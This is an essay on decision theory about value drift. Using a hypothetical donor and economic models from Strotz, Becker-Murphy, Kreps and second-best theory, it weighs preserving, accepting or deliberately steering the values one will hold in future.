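# Choosing which values to acquire when one's values will change anyway

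## The problem and the four possible responses

People's values change over a lifetime, and people can sometimes foresee the change. They then have to make decisions now for a future self who will want different things. Economists have worked on this since the 1950s, mainly as a problem about plans that people later abandon, while philosophers treat it as a problem about rational choice. Both have written a lot about how to plan around a change of values and how to resist one. An agent whose values will change anyway may also be able to influence which new values it acquires.

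A 30-year-old donor gives a tenth of her income to charities that help strangers in poor countries. She expects her sympathy for strangers to fade by the time she is 50, perhaps because she has watched this happen to older colleagues who once felt as she does. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) opens with a similar change, the "dreary safari" from the political left to the right that the playwright Alan Bennett saw some people make as they aged. This change is gradual and lasting, and it has no specific cause.

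The donor's values are the things she wants for their own sake, which now include helping strangers. Value drift is an unchosen change in an agent's values. Drift is unavoidable when the agent cannot reliably prevent it, and the donor believes this is true of hers. The values she will hold at 50 are her successor values. She can respond to the forecast in four ways.

She can ignore the coming change in her values and act as though she will still have the same concerns at 50. She puts money into an ordinary savings account, planning to give it away in twenty years, but at 50 she spends it on a bigger house instead.

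Preservation means putting effort or resources into keeping her present values. She might spend time with other donors or visit the people her money helps. Some people favor preservation in effective altruism, a movement of people who look for the most useful ways to give their money and time. Meissner, in *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift*, writes that losing his altruistic motivation would be "a small moral tragedy to my present self". He is applying the current-values standard, which judges every option, including a change of values, by the values held at the time of choice. It is harder to say how well preservation works. Giving What We Can (GWWC), which runs a public pledge to give away 10% of one's income, found in its 2025 evaluation that pledgers who had begun with a trial pledge stayed with the pledge at much higher rates than the average pledger.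 Those people had tried giving and decided to continue, so the difference may come from who they were to begin with.

Acceptance means letting the change happen and planning around it. The donor might give more now, while she still wants to, and assume she will give nothing after 45. Or she might pay into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go almost only to registered charities. The fund won't stop her from becoming indifferent by 50, but it will keep the money out of her reach. She might also accept the change because it could be for the better. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value drift* points out that people may become wiser and hold more sensible positions with time, in which case the woman of 50 may have good reasons for caring about different things.

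Steering means influencing which new values she acquires, given that some change will occur. Her warmth towards strangers may fade, but other concerns will take its place, such as comfort, her children, her professional standing, or perhaps loyalty to a clinic she has helped run for fifteen years. That loyalty would keep much of her money going to people she now wants to help, though for a different reason. If she joins the clinic's board at 32 because she expects the loyalty to grow, she is steering. She has not preserved her values, because a woman who loves her clinic but is unmoved by strangers elsewhere does not want what she wanted at 30.

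### Which changes count

The donor believes that her sympathy will fade whatever she does, but many changes of value depend on what a person does. Pettigrew describes a recruit who prizes self-direction and joins the police, knowing that new officers nearly always take on the more conformist values of their workplace. The recruit chose the job but not the conformity, so the change is still drift, though the recruit could have avoided it by taking other work. In another of his cases, someone who places little value on family has a child, reasonably confident that family will matter more to them afterwards.

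Most real cases will mix avoidable and unavoidable change. The donor's commitment to giving may fade partly with age and partly through a career among people who never give. She can avoid the career's influence by declining the job, which may be an easy form of preservation. Steering matters most for the change she can't avoid.

A change of belief about means is also different from a change of values. Suppose that at 45 the donor learns that her charity achieves very little, and moves her tenth to another one. What she wants for its own sake has stayed the same. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, makes the same distinction for altruists. He defines drift as the fading of the motivation to do altruistic things, and does not count a switch of cause or method. This is narrower than the general usage, which covers drift in any direction, including towards altruism.

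Some apparent changes of value are really changes of circumstance. Pettigrew's example is a person who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety, but who at both ages wants whatever gives the most physical pleasure. Some economists treat all changes of taste this way. Pettigrew doubts that the approach covers someone who adopts a child, because it is unclear what single preference would favour childlessness before the adoption and parenthood after it. The same doubt applies to the donor. If she has only ever wanted a warm feeling, which she gets from giving at 30 and from a garden at 50, then helping strangers was never among her values, and she would presumably deny that.

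### Strotz on plans that come undone

The standard starting point in economics is the work of Robert Strotz. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person with a fixed stock of consumption to spread over a period running from date 0 to date T. Standing at date τ, this person values a plan C(t) at

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t),t]\, dt$$

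Here u is the satisfaction from consumption at date t, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far that date is from the present, with λ(0) = 1. The best plan spreads the stock so that the satisfaction added by one more unit of consumption, multiplied by the date's weight, is the same at every date.

As time passes, the stock and the satisfactions match what the planner expected, but the weight on each date changes because it depends on how far away that date is. Strotz gives the example of champagne on his birthday. If he values it because of the date, he will give it the same weight in every month of the year. If the weight depends on how far off the birthday is, it will probably rise as the day approaches.

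A small calculation shows how this undoes a plan. Suppose someone gives this year a weight of 1, next year 1/2 and the year after 1/3, and their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending. *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) explains that the best plan then divides the money in proportion to the weights. Someone with 110 to spend will plan to spend 60, 30 and 20. A year later, 50 remains. The year that has just begun now has weight 1 and the one after it 1/2, so the best split is about 33 and 17 instead of the planned 30 and 20, even though the person has had no bad news and made no miscalculation.

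If the weights fall by the same proportion each year, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, someone with 70 plans to use 40, 20 and 10. A year later 30 remains, and the best split is still 20 and 10. Strotz proved that, in general, the planner will confirm the old plan at every later date only if the relative importance of any two future dates stays the same as they approach. If the weights depend only on how far away a date is, they must then take the form λ(t) = k^t, which means discounting at a constant rate. He called this the harmony case. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, shows that other patterns are also consistent if the weights may depend on the calendar date. For example, a person who counts 2040 as half as important as 2035, whatever year it is now, will agree with their later selves about the relative importance of those two years.

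Strotz described three kinds of people outside the harmony case. The spendthrift does not notice the conflict, makes a new best plan at each date, and follows it only until the next revision. Tyson quotes the observation that the resulting spending generally makes no sense afterwards from any point of view, including any of the planner's own.

The second kind sees the conflict and precommits, removing or penalising future options so that a later self must follow the present plan. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, joining the army, and his own choice to draw his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this lost him interest he could have used. He expected the later self to regret the arrangement, at least for a while, since otherwise there would have been no need for it. He was puzzled that people do not precommit more often. His explanation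 was that they do not know their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. The donor has the same reason for hesitating over her fund. At 50 she may need the money for an illness, or know of a better use for it that is not a registered charity.

The third kind of person cannot precommit, or would lose too much by doing so, and therefore chooses the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning. For example, a donor might give more in her thirties because she expects to give nothing in her fifties.

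Later economists called the spendthrift naive and the person who sees the conflict sophisticated, labels that Tyson traces to a 1968 paper by Robert Pollak. A naive agent plans as if its later selves will share its present preferences, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later preferences and plans either to bind its later self or to adapt to it. Shefrin reports that with logarithmic satisfaction, as in the calculation above, a sophisticated planner who cannot precommit spends exactly what a naive one does. With other satisfaction functions, the sophisticated planner may spend more or less than the naive one at the start.

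For the donor, the difference may be large. Savoie compares a savings account with a donor-advised fund for someone who means to give later. The two are about equally good if drift is rare, but if it is common, a dollar that the naive donor leaves in savings is much more likely than a dollar in the fund to go to something other than charity.

### Training a taste

Strotz did not think that people naturally discount at a constant rate, so he gave two explanations of why anyone would. The first is strategic. He argued that a consistent planner should act as if he discounted at a constant rate, namely the rate at which his true weights are falling at the present moment. Shefrin describes a counterexample by Pollak, in which the right rate of spending depends on the whole of the remaining future and not just the present moment. The counterexample shows that Strotz's formula is wrong, but it does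 not undermine his description of the consistent planner.

The paper's second explanation, which comes later, is upbringing. Strotz wrote that children discount the future very steeply, and that parents and social pressure teach them frugality as part of building character. He thought some people learn only to behave consistently. Their tastes stay the same, and they occasionally revert to the old weights and go on a binge. In others, the teaching changes the tastes themselves, so that the original weights are no longer the person's "true" ones. "His tastes have changed", Strotz wrote of such a person, who no longer finds precommitment attractive because he has nothing to guard against.

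The deeper training is an early case of steering. A child's attitude to the future will change with age whatever the parents do, but the parents influence what it becomes. Unlike in the donor's case, other people do the steering, by their own standard, and the child has little say. Strotz called the idea his "own supposition" and offered no data on how training affects tastes. His evidence for the absence of such training was the spending of poor American households, but he acknowledged that the authors he cited attributed this spending to the anxiety of living on a low and irregular income.

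He did not count training among the strategies open to the planner. Both strategies he named take the later preferences as given. Expecting to want the wrong thing later, the precommitter makes it unavailable, and the consistent planner plans around that desire. Thomas Schelling's 1984 lecture on self-command, in the passage that Tyson quotes, likewise describes a rational person seeking "to prevent, to compel, or to alter her own later behavior" by restricting her options. Steering would instead change what she wants, and if it succeeded, her later self would need no restraint.

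Strotz asked whether society should train people in this way but could not settle the question. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and someone has to decide which of them should prevail. He tentatively proposed letting people bind themselves as long as the commitment takes effect a couple of years later, since a man in 1955 can weigh his interests in 1960 against those in 1970 as fairly as anyone can. Under that rule, the donor may commit now the income she will have in her fifties. But the rule relies on her being impartial between her later selves, and her difficulty is that she puts strangers' interests ahead of those of all her later selves.

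### When the tastes themselves change

The donor does not quite fit Strotz's model. In his proof, the satisfactions stay fixed and only their weights change, and he conceded that consistent planning becomes "more involved" when the satisfactions change too. Peter Hammond extended the analysis in 1976. According to Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Hammond set aside whether time or the agent's own conduct changes the tastes, and considered only that preferences reverse between one decision and the next.

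His example is a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The best outcome is to take it while it is harmless and then stop, the next best is never to start, and the worst is to become an addict. But anyone who starts will come to prefer carrying on to stopping. The naive agent starts, intending to stop, and ends up with the worst outcome. The sophisticated agent foresees that they would not stop, rules out that option and never starts. Edward McClennen later added a resolute agent, who starts, stops on schedule because that was the plan, and gets the best outcome. Pettigrew objects that resolute choice, taken as a general rule, would bind people for life to the first comprehensive plan they made, and that it is unclear why past plans should constrain them so tightly. The objection is strong in the donor's case, where the change is lasting. Someone who resolves to log off after five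 minutes has to resist one short temptation, but the donor would have to keep her resolution for decades while no longer caring about its purpose.

In Hammond's tree, unlike the donor's, the person can also keep the preferences he started with. He does so by refusing the drug, so for him the sophisticated choice is also the one that preserves his preferences. The donor will have different values by 50 whichever branch she takes, but her choice may affect which values she acquires. She might become attached to her clinic on one branch and to her house on another, and at 30 she already has preferences about which of these women to become.

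## When steering beats preservation by the agent's present values

At 30 the donor can rank the women she might become by asking what each would do with her money and time, and judging the answer by her present values. Write W(v) for the worth, on that standard, of everything a successor with values v will do. Let u stand for her present values and d for the ones she will have if she lets the drift run its course. An attempt at preservation succeeds with probability p, costs c whether or not it succeeds, and leaves her with d if it fails. Compared with acceptance, it gains her

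$$p\,[W(u)-W(d)]-c$$

Steering towards some other values v has its own probability of success q and its own cost s, so it gains her

$$q\,[W(v)-W(d)]-s$$

Suppose the donor signs a public pledge to give away a tenth of her income for life, and the new value she aims for is pride in keeping her pledges. By her present values, a successor who still holds those values is worth 100, one with the drifted values 20, and one who takes pride in keeping pledges 70. Assume that q, the chance that she can acquire this pride on purpose, is 80%, and that the effort of either steering or preservation reduces the gain by 10. Compared with letting her values drift, steering then gains 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30. If preservation succeeds 30% of the time, it gains 0.3 × 80 − 10 = 14, so steering is better. If it succeeds 70% of the time, it gains 46, and she should try to keep her present values. The two are equal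 when preservation succeeds 50% of the time.

With equal costs, steering has to be 1.6 times as likely to succeed as preservation, because success is worth 80 for preservation and only 50 for steering. Unequal costs can change the answer. If staying the same meant turning down promotions and moving to a city full of other donors, preservation might cost 30 instead of 10, and even a 70% chance of success would gain her only 26. The formulas also assume that a failed attempt does no harm, although a failed attempt at steering might leave her resentful. In the example, failure would have to do active damage, leaving her with values worth −60, to reduce the gain from steering to the 14 that preservation gains at p = 0.3.

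Preservation is steering with one's present values as the target. Replacing v with u turns the second formula into the first. A donor who spends her weekends with other donors so that she will keep caring is already influencing what she will want at 50. People who favour preservation and people who favour steering may therefore agree on principle and disagree only about which values she can reach and what she would have to give up for each.

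The usual argument for preservation is that nobody will pursue your aims as faithfully as a successor who shares them, an idea that also underlies theorems about goal preservation in artificial agents. This is a good reason to think that W(u) is high. But the donor also needs a decent chance of keeping her values, and if she is right that her drift is unavoidable, then p = 0 and she loses c by trying to prevent it and gains nothing.

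### The closest values may not be the best

Partly preserving a value may preserve none of the behavior it used to produce. Suppose that after twenty years of effort the donor still feels half the sympathy for strangers that she feels now, and that each December she chooses between donating and spending the money on her house. With her full sympathy, she would donate every year. With half of it, she may never donate, although she still cares a little. Pride in keeping pledges is further from what she feels at 30, but if she had plenty of it, she would send the money.

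Economists know this pattern from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. An economy has to satisfy several conditions at once to reach its best state. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when it cannot satisfy one of them, satisfying all the others can be a mistake. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a cook who has no chocolate for her chocolate cake. She should buy a cake or make something else rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

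Lancaster's own illustration, which Gradoz quotes, is an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a regulated monopoly. In an economy without other faults, the regulator should set the price at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Here it should generally set the price higher, because a cheap regulated good would draw customers away from the other monopoly's overpriced good, which people already buy too little of. Lancaster proved the general result by deriving the conditions for the best state, adding a constraint that stops one of them from holding, and solving again. In the new solution, the right rule for each remaining good generally depends on how that good interacts with the blocked one.

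The donor's motives may interact in the same way. The table gives invented values of W for two traits, her sympathy for strangers and her attitude to pledges.

| | Holds her pledges lightly | Takes pride in keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| Full sympathy | 100 | 85 |
| Faded sympathy | 20 | 70 |

While the donor's sympathy is strong, she does better if she doesn't feel tightly bound by her pledges, because she will drop a promise to one charity when she finds a better one. Once her sympathy has faded, the same attitude lets her stop giving altogether. The drifted woman in the bottom right corner is worth 50 more than the one in the bottom left, even though she differs from the present woman in two respects rather than one. At 30, the donor may think that pride in keeping pledges is a slightly silly motive and still have good reason to acquire it.

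She can also try to keep her sympathy while building up the pride. If the two attempts are independent, doing both subtracts 20 from her gain and is the best policy when preservation has between about a 36% and a 58% chance of success. At 50%, her net gain is 34, compared with 30 for either effort alone. If the chance is below that range, trying to keep her sympathy isn't worth the effort, and if it is above, the pride is an unnecessary burden.

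The reversal in the table depends on the interaction between pride and sympathy. If pride added or subtracted the same amount whatever became of her sympathy, the donor would do best to keep every other motive as it is. The theorem shows only that closeness to the ideal is an unreliable guide, not how to find the second-best option. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues for applying the mathematics outside economics, including to the choice of moral principles, which lends some support to using it here. But the donor is choosing motives, not principles, so the comparison remains an analogy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* questions even the theory's use in economic policy, describing it as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The donor's table is open to the same complaint, since the argument needs pride to outlast sympathy, which is only an assumption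 built into the numbers.

People who take pride in keeping a pledge also take pride in keeping to its wording. Bill Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge asks very rich people to promise most of their wealth to charity. According to a report covered in InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old*, 79% of the $201 billion that the original signatories have given went to private foundations, where it can sit indefinitely. Even a well-meaning signatory can evidently keep such a promise while the people it was meant for wait. If the donor's successor kept her pledge by leaving the money in a foundation, W(v) might be 30, and steering would leave the donor 2 worse off. So the donor should write the pledge with her successor in mind, perhaps by requiring that the money reach a working charity within the year.

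### Caring about the motive itself

W measures only what the successor does. The donor may also value caring about strangers for its own sake. Suppose she adds m to the worth of any successor who still has her sympathy. Preservation then gains p(80 + m) − 10. At p = 0.3, this exceeds the gain from steering only if m is above 53, so she would have to value the feeling more than half as much as everything a successor with her present values would do. Someone who gives because strangers need help has little reason to value the feeling that much, since the feeling itself doesn't help them.

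Steering is most attractive when a value concerns the state of the world, and least attractive when it concerns a relationship or the kind of person one is. For example, a man who expects to fall out of love with his wife would hardly be content to become someone who looks after her because he takes pride in keeping vows, and she might not be content either. He wants to protect the love, and conduct without it is worth much less to him.

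### How likely the drift is

So far the donor has been certain that she will change. Suppose instead that, if she does nothing, she will lose her sympathy with probability r. If she would have kept it anyway, preservation wastes 10, while steering wastes 10 and may also give her a pride that lowers her worth from 100 to 85. With p = 0.3, preservation now gains 24r − 10 and steering gains 52r − 22. Neither is worthwhile unless r is above about 42%, and steering is better above about 43%. An agent who overestimates the risk of drift can therefore do real damage by steering.

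The altruists who coined this use of "value drift" have tried to measure it. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie reports on 38 people he met in his first year in effective altruism. Sixteen had been giving about half their income or making a comparable effort, and nine of them were still doing so five years later. The other 22 had been giving about a tenth, and eight of them still were. In total, 21 of the 38 (55%) had cut back. The sample is small and drawn from his own contacts, and he suspects it understates the problem because he tends to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with those who leave.

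Other counts are much lower. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, gathered six estimates of how many people leave the movement and also give up the work it recommends. Of 69 people who attended a weekend retreat in 2014, about ten had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. Todd put the chance of dropping out or becoming less involved over five years at about 10% for people who are highly engaged and have friends in the movement, and about 40% for people who have taken a giving pledge but are otherwise not very involved. He expects the rate to fall with time. In one of his illustrations, about 70% of the most engaged stay for their whole careers, which would put r at about 30%, too low for either effort in the example.

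Most of the data comes from donation records. In its 2023–2024 evaluation, Giving What We Can reported that only about 30% of people who had pledged a tenth of their income were recording donations five years later. It also found that average giving fell, mainly because fewer people kept recording significant donations, whereas it had previously found that average giving held steady or rose. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* estimated even higher losses, but also found that those who stay give more over time.

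Some of the missing 70% are surely still giving. One commenter on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* had kept the pledge for ten years and barely reported anything. But when the organisation surveyed people who don't record their donations, it found no clear sign that most of them were donating. A commenter on the 2023–2024 evaluation pointed out that the organisation estimates that only 59.4% record a donation even in the first year. The share who record therefore falls by roughly half over five years, from about 59% to about 30%. This is close to Savoie's figure. At r = 50%, steering in the example gains 4 and preservation gains 2.

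These figures all measure giving or involvement, but the donor is asking about values. Someone who gives less after moving to a new city may care as much as before but find it harder to act. A commenter raised this objection with Savoie, who agreed that such people are very different from those whose values have changed, but said he used "value drift" for both. People whose values are intact need better circumstances rather than new values, so r is probably lower than the raw counts. The commenter had recently had a baby, and other altruists kept assuming that she no longer cared about doing good. Because altruists pass on opportunities informally, she feared that those who expect parents to contribute less would offer them fewer opportunities, and so help cause the drop they expected.

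The donor is planning twenty years ahead, and the movement is too young to have data over that long a period. In 2020 most of its members were under 35, and Todd was unsure whether children, houses and middle age would lead many of them to leave. Her own confidence is also a poor guide. Savoie writes that most of the people he spoke to about drift, including many who had drifted, had been very confident of staying altruistic. The donor is unusual in expecting to change. She bases this on what happened to her older colleagues, which is sensible if they were once like her.

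### Whether the drift is really unavoidable

A donor who already half wants the bigger house has a motive for believing that she can't help losing interest in strangers. Savoie's respondents gave mixed reasons for their drift, but for many of them a large part was played by a new job, a new city, marriage or children, most of which people choose. If the donor could keep her sympathy by turning down one job, her p is high and she isn't justified in calling the drift unavoidable.

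She might also keep her motivation by making friends in the movement, though Todd's figures may overstate how much this would protect an outsider who joins for that reason. Among the retreat's attendees, 4% of the speakers had dropped out, against 20% of the others. Todd had expected social ties to matter most before he looked at the numbers. But the organisers presumably picked speakers who were already committed, and committed people also make friends in a movement more readily. She could find out without much effort by attending for a year.

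She should be as suspicious of her estimate of q as of her estimate of p. If she lacks the persistence to keep seeing other donors, she may also lack the persistence to build up pride in her pledges. When q equals p and the two options are equally burdensome, steering is always worse because its target is worth less. So she needs a reason to think steering would be easier. She might have one if the new value grows out of concerns that strengthen with age anyway, such as her reputation or her standing with her children, while her sympathy would have to survive against them. If she can't name any such reason, she has no case for steering. She should also be wary if the values she proposes to acquire would immediately make her life more comfortable.

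### When the direction is unknown

The donor may know that she will change without knowing how. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose now between sets of options, later known as menus, and pick one item from the chosen set later. Someone who knows what she will want should value a menu as much as its best item. If she expects to prefer the clinic to a school, a fund that can pay for either is worth as much to her as a fund for the clinic alone. But someone unsure of her future tastes may strictly prefer the open fund to both a clinic-only fund and a school-only fund, and no single ranking of clinic and school can account for that.

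Kreps assumed that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. He also assumed that if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they add nothing to a larger menu that contains it. He proved that, for a finite set of options, a person whose ranking of menus meets these conditions chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes s and valued a menu A at

$$V(A)=\sum_s \max_{x\in A} U(x,s)$$

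Suppose the donor has two possible future tastes. Under the first, the clinic is worth 10 and the school 4, and under the second, the clinic is worth 3 and the school 9. Summed over both tastes, a fund for the clinic alone is worth 10 + 3 = 13, and a fund for the school alone is worth 4 + 9 = 13. A fund that lets her choose later is worth 10 + 9 = 19, because under either taste she can choose whichever project she values more.

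More than one list of tastes can fit the same choices in Kreps's model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enlarged the set of menus that the person compares and showed that the list is then essentially unique. That list may still not match the tastes she later has. Ahn and Sarver compared the choice of menu with the later choice from it to work out when a person correctly anticipates her future choices and when she overlooks some of her future tastes entirely. Savoie's confident altruists seem to have overlooked one of theirs.

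The formula poses a difficulty for the donor because it has the later taste both pick the item and determine its worth. Under the current-values standard, the later taste still picks the item, but the donor's present values determine its worth. If the bigger house is added to the open fund's menu, a successor who cares mainly about comfort will take it, although the donor at 30 values it at zero. The larger menu is then worse than the smaller one, which Kreps's assumption rules out. Dekel and colleagues drop that assumption and allow a person to prefer commitment in some contingencies.

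Savoie similarly writes that keeping one's options open is valuable when drift is rare but makes it easier to slip when drift is common. He suggests a degree in development economics over one in general economics, because it leads to fewer well-paid jobs outside charity. His warning applies more to the risk that the donor will spend the money on the house than to the risk that she will give it to the school. A donor-advised fund prevents her from spending the money on the house but still lets her choose among nearly all charities. By her present values, though, that choice is worth having only if she will later use it to respond to something that matters to her now, such as news about which charity works. If her later preference for the school were a whim, she would do better to commit the money to the clinic.

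Uncertainty about direction also weakens the case for steering early. Suppose the donor's values are certain to drift, but are equally likely to end up worth 20 or 90 by her present standard. The average is 55, so steering towards 70 gains her only 2, while preservation with a 30% chance of success gains 3.5. If she could wait and steer only if she was heading for 20, she would gain 30 half the time, or 15 on average. But by age 40 she may be less able to change course, and may have lost some of the sympathy that would make her want to. To benefit from waiting, she would have to arrange the check at age 30, perhaps by asking a friend who shares her present values to tell her when she has begun to change.

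## Tastes as a stock that can be built up

If the donor joins the clinic's board at 32, she is counting on her loyalty to it growing as she works there. Economists theorize that such attachments grow because doing something leaves behind a little skill, familiarity or craving, which makes doing it again more rewarding. A person who understands this can decide what to like later, much as they decide how much to save.

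### Learning to enjoy music

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall attributed this to a change in the man. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that the man's tastes need not have changed. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behavior by prices and incomes.

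In their account, the listener doesn't want records or hours in an armchair for their own sake. He uses them to produce what Stigler and Becker call music appreciation, and his satisfaction is

$$U = U(M, Z)$$

Here M is the amount of appreciation he produces and Z stands for everything else he enjoys. The function U stays the same all his life. At age j he produces

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j)$$

where t is the time he gives to music and S is his stock of musical training and experience. The larger the stock, the more appreciation he gets from another hour. The stock depends on his past listening and on his education, E:

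$$S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

Stigler and Becker called this kind of stock consumption capital.

Suppose the listener's time is worth $20 an hour, and that as a beginner he gets one unit of appreciation from each hour, so a unit costs him $20. After ten years of listening he gets two units from an hour, so a unit costs $10. Even with fixed tastes, people generally take more of something when it gets cheaper, so he might now take five units a week instead of three. His friends would say he has come to love music, while Stigler and Becker would say appreciation has become cheaper for him. He may even spend less time listening, since five units now take two and a half hours and three units used to take three hours.

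The beginner's true cost is lower than $20, because an hour of listening also adds to his stock. If that addition will save him time worth $5 later, the true cost of the first unit is $15. Someone who takes this into account will listen more when young than his immediate enjoyment would justify, as an investment in a future taste.

A harmful addiction, unlike a beneficial one, makes later consumption less enjoyable. Heroin gives its user euphoria, but each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses will give. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only a little as it takes more heroin to produce, he will take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria. Stigler and Becker add that a user who foresaw this and started anyway is better off than if someone had stopped him.

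They use the same idea to explain why older people change their ways less than the young when the world changes. The old have more capital suited to their former circumstances and fewer years to benefit from building up new capital, so they would change less even if the young were no more open-minded. For the donor, this is a reason to join the clinic at 32 rather than 48.

### A stock that grows and fades

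Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, made the stock part of what a person enjoys or suffers from directly. Satisfaction at date t is

$$u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]$$

where c is consumption of the habit-forming good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is the stock that past consumption of c has left. The stock changes at the rate

$$\dot S(t) = c(t) - \delta S(t) - h[D(t)]$$

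Consumption adds to it, and a fraction δ fades in each period. D is spending on changing the stock directly, for instance on a course for people who want to stop smoking. Becker and Murphy allow this spending to build up a stock as well as run it down. The person chooses consumption and D to maximize

$$U(0) = \int_0^T e^{-\sigma t}\, u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]\,dt$$

subject to a lifetime budget, where σ is the rate at which they discount the future. A constant σ puts this person in what Strotz called the harmony case, so they will carry out the plan they make today without having to bind themselves.

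Another unit of stock may raise or lower satisfaction and earnings in every later period until it fades. Becker and Murphy discount these effects and include their total in the full price of consuming now. The full price of a drink is what the bar charges plus the value of the harm it will do later. For a donor, the full price of an hour at the clinic is the value of the hour minus the value of the attachment it will leave. An agent chooses its future tastes by choosing what to consume at these full prices. It can also change the stock by spending on D, until another dollar would produce a change worth less than a dollar.

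Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more of it later. This property is adjacent complementarity, a term they take from Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal. It isn't enough that past consumption makes another unit more enjoyable, because a forward-looking person also counts what that unit will do to the stock. The extra enjoyment has to outweigh the rise in the full price. Near a steady level of consumption, this happens when

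$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

The coefficient α_cS measures how much a larger stock raises the enjoyment of another unit. The coefficient α_SS is negative, and its size measures how quickly each further addition to the stock becomes less helpful or more harmful. Suppose α_SS is −1 and the person discounts the future at 5% a year. If a fifth of the stock fades each year, α_cS must be above about 2.2 for a habit to form. If half of it fades, the threshold is about 0.95. People form habits more easily when the later consequences fade quickly or matter little to them.

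Becker and Murphy meant the definition to cover good habits as well as bad ones. Their examples include work, religion, jogging and other people, and an attachment to a clinic would also fit.

When adjacent complementarity is strong, there is a critical size of stock, above which the stock grows and below which it shrinks. Suppose that the donor's attachment to the clinic fades by a fifth each year, that each visit adds one unit, and that she wants to make 0.25S − 0.5 visits a year when her stock is S. With a stock of 10 she wants to make two visits, exactly enough to replace what fades. With a stock of 12 she wants 2.5 visits and loses 2.4 units, so her attachment grows. With a stock of 8 she wants 1.5 visits and loses 1.6 units, so her attachment shrinks and will eventually disappear.

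On these numbers the donor, starting from nothing, would never begin visiting the clinic for pleasure. But at 32 she still cares about its patients. If she visits four times a year for their sake, her stock passes 10 in the fourth year, and the attachment will then grow without help from her sympathy. A weaker attempt to steer her values may have no lasting effect. If she visits only twice a year, her stock will approach 10 but never pass it, and the attachment will disappear once her sympathy is gone.

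Becker and Murphy describe a harmful version of the same process. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may build up enough of a stock to remain addicted after the stress ends, although he would never have become addicted at home. They note that most American veterans of Vietnam gave up drugs on their return, but many others did not or turned to alcohol. In both cases a temporary motive leaves behind a lasting one, though the donor arranges this on purpose.

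### Deciding whether a taste is worth the price

Suppose a man's employer may send him abroad for ten years. He dislikes the food there but can learn to like it. Learning would reduce his satisfaction by 6 units now and add 1 unit in each year he spends abroad. If he is certain to go, he gains 10 − 6 = 4 units. If there is only an even chance, he loses 1 unit on average (5 − 6 = −1) and should leave his tastes alone. Learning to like the food breaks even when the chance of going is 60%.

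These figures weight all ten years equally. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, the ten years of better meals are worth about 7.7 now, and the gain from learning to like the food falls to 1.7 if he is sure to go. At discount rates above about 10.6%, learning to like it isn't worth it even if he is sure to go. It also isn't worth it if the posting lasts only five years, with or without discounting, which is Stigler and Becker's point about the old.

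He may also be able to wait and learn to like the food during his first year abroad. He would miss that year's enjoyment and gain 9 − 6 = 3, but he would have to learn only if he went. At an even chance of going, waiting is worth 1.5 on average, compared with −1 for learning now. Learning now is better only if the chance of going is above about 86%.

The man can wait because he will still want to enjoy his meals once he is abroad, so his present and later selves agree about what makes the taste worth having. The donor may see no reason at 50 to acquire a loyalty to the clinic, so she can't leave the job to her later self. The man's difficulty also comes from a change in his circumstances, since he isn't at risk of losing his liking for the food at home. If imported food gave him the same extra enjoyment for 0.7 a year, he could keep his tastes as they are and gain 3 from a certain move. If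 the chance of moving were even, he would gain 1.5 on average, as much as by waiting to learn.

A less thoughtful traveller would make none of these calculations. Economists had modelled habit before Becker and Murphy, including Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Robert Pollak, whose work on naive and sophisticated planners came up earlier. In these earlier models, past consumption affects what people want now, but people ignore how their current choices will affect what they want later. Becker and Murphy call this behavior myopic. A myopic traveller would never pay 6 in advance, though he might come to like the local food by accident if it was so cheap that he ate it anyway.

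Forward-looking and myopic people both form habits, so we can't tell which kind people are just from the fact that they have habits. The two kinds differ in how they respond to news about the future. If the government announces that cigarettes will cost more next year, a forward-looking smoker has a reason to cut down now, because the habit will soon be more expensive to keep. A myopic smoker waits until the price rises before cutting down.

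### Buying patience

Stigler and Becker wrote that they knew of no significant behavior that had been illuminated by the idea that people discount the future, and that stable tastes, applied consistently, implied a discount rate of zero. Twenty years later, in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (1997), Becker and Casey Mulligan accepted that people discount the future, but argued that people can spend time and money to discount it less. Schooling is one of their examples, since it turns students' attention towards their later lives.

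In a version with two periods, a person who spends X on becoming more patient has the lifetime satisfaction

$$u_1 + \beta(X)\,u_2$$

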